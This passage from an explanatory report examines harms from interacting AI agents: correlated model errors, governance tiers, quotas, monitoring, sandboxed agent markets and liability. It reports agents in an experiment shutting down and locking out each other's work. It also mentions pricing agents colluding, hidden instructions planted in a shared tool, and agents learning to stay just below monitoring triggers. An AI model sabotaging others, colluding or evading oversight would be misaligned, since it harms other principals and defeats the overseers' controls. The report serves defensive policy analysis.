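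There is some evidence of conflict outside the laboratory, as Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had observed in real use. Three agents each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately, and began to shut down each other's work and lock each other out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A single manager who gave all three instructions would have delegated badly, but if three managers had each given one, none of the instructions would have been unreasonable by itself.

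Groups of agents run by one organisation have already caused harm in real use. For agents with separate principals, the evidence is mostly experimental.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

There is also evidence on correlated failure, which doesn't require agents to interact. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time to build a game, 18 chose the same name for their part of the code. A clash of names is harmless, but the same tendency could lead many agents to make the same bad investment.

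Small differences between agents can help a group complete more work. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and could complete up to eight jobs. With one model, Sol, they completed 6 on average. The average fell to about 5.1 when every agent in a group also saw the same number, and rose to 7.25 when each saw a different number. The most popular option received about the same share of requests in both cases. The different numbers mainly spread the requests more evenly, so fewer groups crowded into one option. This remedy requires someone to hand out the numbers, and another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever it saw.

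Models from different companies also make correlated mistakes, which limits the value of combining them as a precaution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors that always rise and fall together. For human forecasters the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

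A formula shows why this matters. Suppose that *N* forecasters make errors of similar size, with an average correlation of *r* between them. Averaging their forecasts leaves this share of one forecaster's error, measured as variance:

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*.

The second part shrinks as more forecasters join, but the first part does not. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar limit when they gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. After they removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the remainders were so correlated across models that averaging even a very large number of models would leave about 48% of a single model's variance.

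| Average correlation between errors | Error left with 3 forecasters | With 10 | With an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.2 (typical for people) | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.48 (the trading models) | 65% | 53% | 48% |
| 0.77 (the forecasting models) | 85% | 79% | 77% |

Voting among models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Part of this agreement may have come from the questions, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone.

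Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions. After correcting for tempting wrong answers, they still found more shared mistakes than chance would produce. They also identified pairs of models that fail less alike by compressing the two models' answers together, since a compression program saves more space when two texts share patterns. On a scale of agreement in mistakes, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 and the least similar scored 0.086. An organisation could use such a test to choose its models, but even the least similar pairs made more of the same mistakes than chance would predict.

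It is less clear what makes models' mistakes similar. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models behaved more alike and that sharing a developer made no significant difference. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, but they found substantially more similar errors among models from the same developer. They compared over 350 models, while Ross and colleagues compared only 21 pairs drawn from seven models, so I trust the larger study more on whether sharing a developer matters. Using models from several developers probably helps, then, but less so as models improve.

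Correlated behaviour isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of language models rose, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. Then the researchers gave every model the same market commentary, which wrongly claimed that the available estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone. The test was severe because the commentary was unanimous and told the models to trade on the lower estimate.

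When one bank runs several fraud-detection agents, it can choose models that fail differently and test them together, so a shared blind spot results from the bank's own faulty delegation. In a market, each firm chooses its own model. Ross and colleagues point out that every firm has a reason to use the most capable model, even if a more varied mix would be better for everyone. A firm that switched to a weaker but more unusual model would lose some accuracy every day, and the other firms' agents would still all respond to a false report in the same way.

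## Do these harms need different adaptation tools?

Switching to less common trading models would protect a market only if many firms did it together. This suggests that harms among many agents need their own category if it would lead people to measures they would otherwise miss. If narrow permissions, confirmation steps and careful supervision already work, the category of faulty delegation covers these harms well enough.

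### Who can reach the other agents

Reid and colleagues sort deployments of AI agents by how much governance the interacting agents are sure to share. Their August 2026 report for the Australian government has three tiers:

- **One organisation governs all the agents.** A retailer that owns both a stock agent and a purchasing agent can inspect, test, rewrite or stop either of them.
- **Several organisations share a framework.** Sellers in an online marketplace each control their own agents. The marketplace controls what passes between the agents, through terms that bind the sellers and through technical systems such as message formats and identity checks.
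- **There is no common authority.** On the open internet, an agent meets other agents whose owners may be impossible to identify. Its own owner can restrict it to a few harmless actions, or adopt voluntary standards and let it deal only with agents that meet them.

One of their examples shows how a careful principal loses control once a second organisation is involved. A buyer's agent sends a supplier's agent a structured order for coffee, with the delivery date 03-07-2026 and the quantity 18. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier understands 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents handle the order correctly, and neither company would find the problem by testing its own agent. Either could spell out the month and the unit, but only if it knew that the other side read them differently. An agreement between the companies, or a marketplace that both use, can define the terms for everyone.

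A company can also lose control without deciding to. If it builds a customer-service agent for people and a customer sends an agent instead, its system now includes an agent it doesn't govern.

The planning office accepts comments from anyone and has no common authority over the residents' agents. It could create a shared framework by requiring agents to register and accept a limit on duplicate comments.

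Reid and colleagues describe two gaps that arise when several organisations run agents in a shared environment. The population-scale monitoring gap is that each organisation can see everything its own agents do, but not the pattern those agents form with other organisations' agents. The joint evaluation gap is that no organisation can test the whole system, because it can't inspect the other organisations' agents or copy them into a test. A retailer that owns all its agents has neither problem. Both gaps are harder to close on the open internet, because no platform mediates between the agents.

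### Two sets of tools

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance before the harmful use, defence before the first harm and remedy after it. These three stages apply both to tools for a single delegation and to tools for a whole population of agents.

| Stage | Delegation tool and who operates it | Population tool and who operates it | Status of the population tool |
|---|---|---|---|
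| Avoidance | The principal sets narrow permissions and spending limits | The operator of a shared resource sets quotas or charges for all users | Quotas exist; charges based on the harm to others are mostly proposals |
| Avoidance | An organisation tests its own agents together | Several organisations test their agents in a shared environment | Early development |
| Avoidance | An organisation uses a mixture of models | A platform or regulator makes firms disclose their models, or limits reliance on one | Proposal |
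| Defence | The principal approves large purchases | A platform or regulator delays every agent's deals before they take effect | Cooling-off periods exist for consumers; for agents this is a proposal |
| Defence | The principal monitors and stops its own agent | A platform or exchange monitors all agents and can pause them | Exists within single markets, not across platforms |
| Remedy | Parties to a chain of contracts claim against one another | Courts divide the loss among contributors, or a fund pays the victims | Exists for other harms |
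| Remedy | An organisation investigates its own failures | An industry body or public agency collects reports from everyone | Public databases exist; sharing of near misses is a proposal |

Several of the population tools are delegation tools used on a larger scale, by somebody with authority over many principals instead of by the principal. Agent identifiers have no separate row because most of the population tools depend on them.

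### Telling one agent's owner from another's

A quota fails if one user can pose as fifty. Suppose a ticket site sells each customer at most four tickets, and a tout gets 200 by sending fifty agents under different names. If each agent has to show a credential that links it to a verified person or company, the site can tell that all fifty act for the same customer and sell the tout only four tickets.

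Computer scientists call the tout's trick a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) treats identifiers as one part of a wider set of shared systems outside the agents. These systems identify agents, shape their interactions, and detect and remedy harmful behaviour. For example, a commitment device lets agents make promises that others can rely on. On the booking server, where an extra request leaves its sender 0.8 better off, the ten users could each deposit 1 with a program that returns the money only if their agent doesn't send the extra request. Sending it would then leave a user 0.2 worse off.

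Each user would still prefer to stay out and let the other nine abstain. The program can prevent this by taking effect only if all ten sign up. A user who refuses then ends at −1 with everyone else, while a user who signs ends at 0. So a small, known group can make its own rule without a higher authority, but the same agreement among ten thousand strangers would fail if even one refused.

Identification is the most advanced of the three functions. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a payment system in Australia that lets the shop and the banks recognise when an agent makes a purchase. Reid and colleagues say that technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them. They compare this with Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections almost universal. Companies that host agents can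 give them identifiers, but people who run agents on their own computers have no equivalent issuer. A credential is also hard to withdraw from an agent that runs for months, because many of the parties who check it may never learn that it was cancelled.

Casper and Mindermann (2026) add in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that some popular agents ignore even the simple files website owners use to state what automated visitors may access.

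Identifiers alone are also not enough. If all ten thousand residents had verified agents, the planning office would know whose agents had flooded it, but it would still be flooded.

### Quotas and charges

Suppose a company gives a team of agents a shared daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent does its own job better if it uses credits freely, so the pool runs out well before the next day and every agent has to stop, even those that used very little. Reid and colleagues, who give this example, also cite simulations in which groups of language models shared resources such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

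As on the booking server, a company that tells its agents to hold back loses out to competitors that don't, so Reid and colleagues want the shared framework to enforce limits. They draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can sustain a shared resource if they monitor its use, enforce quotas and increase the penalties for repeated violations.

Quotas are simple, but they treat urgent and trivial requests alike, while a charge can separate them. Suppose an extra request on the booking server is worth 5 to each of two users with urgent needs and 1 to each of the other eight. As before, each request causes a loss of 0.2 for every user, or 2 for the group.

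| Rule | Who sends a request | Total value to senders | Total loss from delays | Result for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | All ten | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| No extra requests | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge of 1.8 per request | The two urgent users | 10 | 4 | +6 |

A sender who pays 1.8 and loses 0.2 to delays bears the full cost of 2, so only the urgent users send. The payments don't affect the group's total if the operator returns the money to the users.

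To set the charge, the operator has to know how much each request burdens other users, which depends on how many users there are. Charges also favour people with more money as well as people with more urgent needs. A planning office that charged for comments would discourage poorer residents from taking part, so merging duplicate comments would be fairer there.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar charge for adding text to a database that many agents consult. An agent that adds 95% redundant text would pay a high fee, because it makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate, while an agent that adds new, verified information would pay little. The paper also suggests a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on financial transaction taxes, to discourage agents from sending huge numbers of messages just because each one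 costs almost nothing. It acknowledges that such a tax has risks, and that a redundancy fee would be wrong where some repetition is useful.

Online services already limit how many requests a user can send, and many charge for use. But these charges usually cover the provider's costs, not the harm to other users.

### Monitoring, reporting and testing together

Suppose twenty sellers use pricing agents in the same marketplace. Each seller sees that its own agent raised a price by 1% and that a few competitors followed. Only the marketplace operator can see all twenty prices rising together for weeks. To close the monitoring gap, the framework would need tools for collecting data from every seller, detecting such patterns, and slowing down or suspending the agents involved.

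Competitors may be reluctant to hand over sensitive data, but they can share less of it. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that banks use for international payments, in which thirteen banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer data. However, Casper and Mindermann find that most monitoring of agents still takes place inside individual systems.

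Both Reid and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues would connect this monitoring to automatic pauses, like the trading halts on stock exchanges. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the market first slow down a group of unusually fast agents or charge them more, and pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort. Both teams want to keep the triggers secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. US stock exchanges, by contrast, publish how far prices must fall to halt trading. Secrecy makes the rule harder to evade, but also makes it harder for users to prepare for a pause or challenge one.

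Reports of past failures would help too. Reid and colleagues point out that public collections such as the AI Incident Database record only harms that have become public. Companies also find many less dramatic failures internally, but are reluctant to report them because they worry about their reputation. Casper and Mindermann see shared reporting as a common interest and compare it to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data.

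Pooling reports matters more when the harm arises between organisations. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a tool that thousands of agents use. Each company may notice only one strange request, but fifty such reports in a day would point to the tool. To reconstruct what happened, investigators also need records that match across organisations. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign a log of its own agents' actions. The organisation couldn't later change its account, though the signature wouldn't prove that the log was true.

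Joint testing would address the second gap. A marketplace would provide a copy of its environment, and members would enter their agents and watch what happened over many rounds, including after a deliberate fault such as a delayed message. Without a shared environment, a company can test its agent against others it builds itself, perhaps copies of the same agent. Reid and colleagues consider this less reliable, and the pricing experiments support their view, since trained programs colluded less well with unfamiliar opponents.

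Reid and colleagues report that several projects are developing shared test environments. However, none can cover every combination of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Each combination also needs repeated runs because the agents don't always behave the same way. Results go out of date too, since a booking agent that passed its test alongside a handful of others might face dozens of new ones six months later.

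### Variety among models

A single organisation can vary the models behind its own agents, but it may not know which models other organisations use. Reid and colleagues say a shared agreement would have to require disclosure.

A regulator could go further and limit the share of a market that relies on one model. The benefit would be modest. Suppose every firm uses the same model, and a rule spreads them equally among four. If the models' errors have an average correlation of 0.48, as Ross and colleagues found for trading models, the formula for combined errors gives

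0.48 + 0.52/4 = 0.61.

The variance of the market's average error would fall by 39%. If the correlation were 0.77, as it was for the forecasting models in the last section, it would fall by only about 17%. Some firms would also have to use a worse model, so the rule could increase ordinary errors while reducing shared ones.

### Sandboxed markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose combining many of these tools in a single market. They worry that very general abilities could first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one powerful system. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and another analyse them, while a coordinating agent writes a financial report that none of them could produce alone. If such networks became able to do most of what people can do, tests of individual agents might not reveal it.

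Their solution is a "sandbox", a controlled environment in which agents can trade services with one another but have only limited access to the outside world. An agent that wanted to work there would go through the following steps:

1. Its owner registers it under an identifier that nobody can forge and that links it to a verified person or company.
2. It registers a role, such as data analyst, which determines the tools and data it can use.
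3. Before it accepts a high-stakes task, it deposits a bond.
4. It pays for burdens it places on others, such as heavy use of computing resources.
5. The market records its transactions in a log that nobody can alter and watches for signs that a group of agents is becoming unusually capable or powerful.
6. A person checks its output before it affects systems outside.
7. If an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the victim or to an insurance pool.

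A bond has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If an agent's owner could gain £500 by cheating, and the overseer catches one cheat in five, the bond must be above £2,500. But a bond doesn't deter harm that involves no misconduct. No agent on the booking server misbehaved, so every agent would get its money back. The bonds and roles are therefore delegation tools, while the charges, pauses and monitoring of groups act on the population of agents.

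The proposal has a built-in conflict, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Agents' work is valuable because it affects the outside world, but each connection to that world is also a way for harm to get out. They doubt that human checkers could keep up with a very large number of transactions. They also expect safety checks to make agents slower and more expensive, so careful agents might lose business to careless ones unless buyers paid extra for certified safety. The market's operator would also have a lot of power, so anyone who captured that role could switch off the market's protections.

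It is also unclear why owners would enter a strict market if their agents could earn more outside it. Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreements to prevent safe havens, but these would be hard to achieve. They say many of their measures have yet to be fully developed in practice, so their proposal is still an untested design, though some of its components are familiar.

### When no single contributor caused the loss

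If prevention fails, a victim may want compensation, but no single contributor caused the loss. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that groups of agents could have a legal structure like a company's, which lets a victim sue the firm without finding the responsible employee. That could work for agents that form an organised team, but the residents' agents belong to strangers, so there is no organisation to sue.

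Under joint liability, several wrongdoers who together cause a single injury can each be liable for all of it. The victim can collect the full amount from one of them, who can then try to recover part of it from the others. This protects the victim if some of the wrongdoers are bankrupt or untraceable, but it can be harsh on someone who contributed very little to the injury.

Market-share liability comes from a drug case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell sued several manufacturers of DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Her mother had taken it while pregnant, and Sindell blamed it for a tumour she later developed. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. California's Supreme Court allowed her to sue the manufacturers of a substantial share of the drug together. Each would have to pay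 its market share of the damages unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills. The court decided in 1988 that each company owed only its own share.

Suppose the planning office pays staff £20 an hour to process the flood of comments. The 1,670 hours of work would cost £33,400. Collecting £3.34 from each of ten thousand residents would hardly be worthwhile, but the office might be able to sue the companies that supplied the agents.

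| Supplier | Share of comments | Payment under market-share liability |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50% | £16,700 |
| Company B | 30% | £10,020 |
| Company C | 20% | £6,680 |

If Company B were bankrupt, the office would lose £10,020 under market-share liability, but under joint liability it could recover the full £33,400 from A or C.

Dividing the loss is easier here than in Sindell's case, where one unknown company had made the pills her mother took and the others had nothing to do with her injury. The planning office knows who sent each comment, and every comment added to its work. Establishing fault is harder. Sindell accused the manufacturers of selling a dangerous drug without proper testing or warnings, and market-share liability only addressed her inability to identify which one had harmed her. In the planning office case, no supplier sold a defective product, so a court would first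 need a duty that the suppliers had broken, such as a rule that their agents must combine duplicate comments.

A compensation fund can compensate people without deciding who was at fault. In the United States, people with vaccine injuries can receive money from such a fund without proving negligence. A tax on each vaccine dose, set at 75 cents per disease the dose prevents, pays for it. If a marketplace handled 10 million agent transactions a year and expected £50,000 of losses that it couldn't attribute to anyone, a levy of half a penny per transaction would cover them. But careful and careless owners would pay the same levy. To encourage safer behaviour, Tomašev and colleagues propose that insurers charge higher premiums for riskier agents.

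All three arrangements already exist for other harms, although US courts have mostly rejected market-share liability or confined it to DES cases. For agents, they are still mostly ideas. The companion report on agents in the Singapore Consensus describes methods for pricing agents' failures and attributing responsibility for them as still at an early stage.

### Ordinary limits, applied to everyone

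The best evidence against a separate set of tools is that ordinary limits on individual agents also weaken the interactions between them. In the flash crash model, four programs that each add 0.3 to a price fall of 1 produce a fall that grows without bound. If each owner sets a tighter selling limit that reduces the program's addition to 0.2, the four together add 0.8 and the total fall is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Owners can use a selling limit, which is a simple delegation tool, without a theory of emergence.

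Clearance periods, which delay when a deal takes effect, work in a similar way. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000, realises that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A clearance period would give the company time to cancel. The same delay could also stabilise a market. Suppose many households' agents switch to the cheapest insurer, which raises its price in response, so they all move to the next one. If a switch took a week to take effect, the insurers would have time to respond before the next wave.

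Narrow permissions help too, because an agent that can't send payments can't join a rush to withdraw money. Reid and colleagues say none of the failures they discuss is entirely new. Bargaining in bad faith, tacit collusion and the overuse of shared resources have long histories in human markets, they say, but agents make such failures faster and larger and leave people fewer chances to intervene. A platform or regulator could therefore make the tools that principals already use compulsory, without needing a new category of harm.

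But the selling limits in the model help only if enough owners adopt them:

| Owners who tighten their limit | Size of each round compared with the last | Eventual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 1.2 | No limit |
| 1 of 4 | 1.1 | No limit |
| 2 of 4 | 1.0 | No limit |
| 3 of 4 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.8 | 5 |

The runaway continues even if one or two owners tighten the limit. The new element is therefore a common rule, which requires information about the whole group and a way to bind its members. No principal can supply these alone, but a small group can sometimes agree on a rule, as the ten booking users did with their deposits.

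Supporters of the faulty delegation view can reply that common rules aren't special to crowds of agents, since the law also requires seatbelts and fire doors. But a seatbelt protects a driver even if nobody else wears one, and a spending limit reduces a company's losses from its own agent's mistakes even if other companies don't set one. An owner who limits an agent's contribution to a shared harm benefits very little until others do the same, and a single owner can't carry out joint testing or monitoring of the whole population at all.

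### Current expert advice

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, treats interactions between agents as a separate concern without deciding whether they are a separate kind of harm. Casper and Mindermann define multi-agent stability, the sixth of ten principles in the companion report, as resilience against failures that come from the interactions themselves, such as feedback loops and errors that spread. The principle assigns duties to different parties:

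- **Developers** set rules for how agents delegate and share information, and work out how errors could spread or accumulate.
- **Deployers** keep within those rules and test for behaviour that emerges between agents, even if each agent has passed its own tests.
- **All of them together** design controls for failures that compound or happen at the same time, and test across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

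Some companies already do part of this. Anthropic, for example, limits how many agents can run in one session of its managed service and how far they can pass tasks on. These limits apply within one customer's group of agents. The shared duties would reach strangers' agents, but the principle doesn't name anyone to organise them.

A separate section on infrastructure and institutions goes beyond individual deployments. It calls for ways to track agents' reputations, settle disputes between them and make contracts, and for markets to adapt to agents as participants. Casper and Mindermann doubt that existing institutions will adapt fast enough. They also say that the companion report doesn't cover risks that spread through society to people who have nothing to do with an agent's operation. Those people include the planning office staff and any resident whose application is delayed by the flood.

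The consensus is good evidence of what experts consider important, but not of whether the tools work. Its contributors regard practices for groups of agents as less mature than those taken from ordinary security engineering. They also point out that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent AI incidents, and that market incentives alone were not enough to prevent them.

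The weakest point is the open internet, where nobody has authority over all the agents. Reid and colleagues write that a harmful cascade there could spread through several platforms and registries, and that no single operator could stop it. The individual techniques for stopping one are familiar from stock exchanges and computer security. But the operators have no forum for planning a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one and interrupted the others' business.
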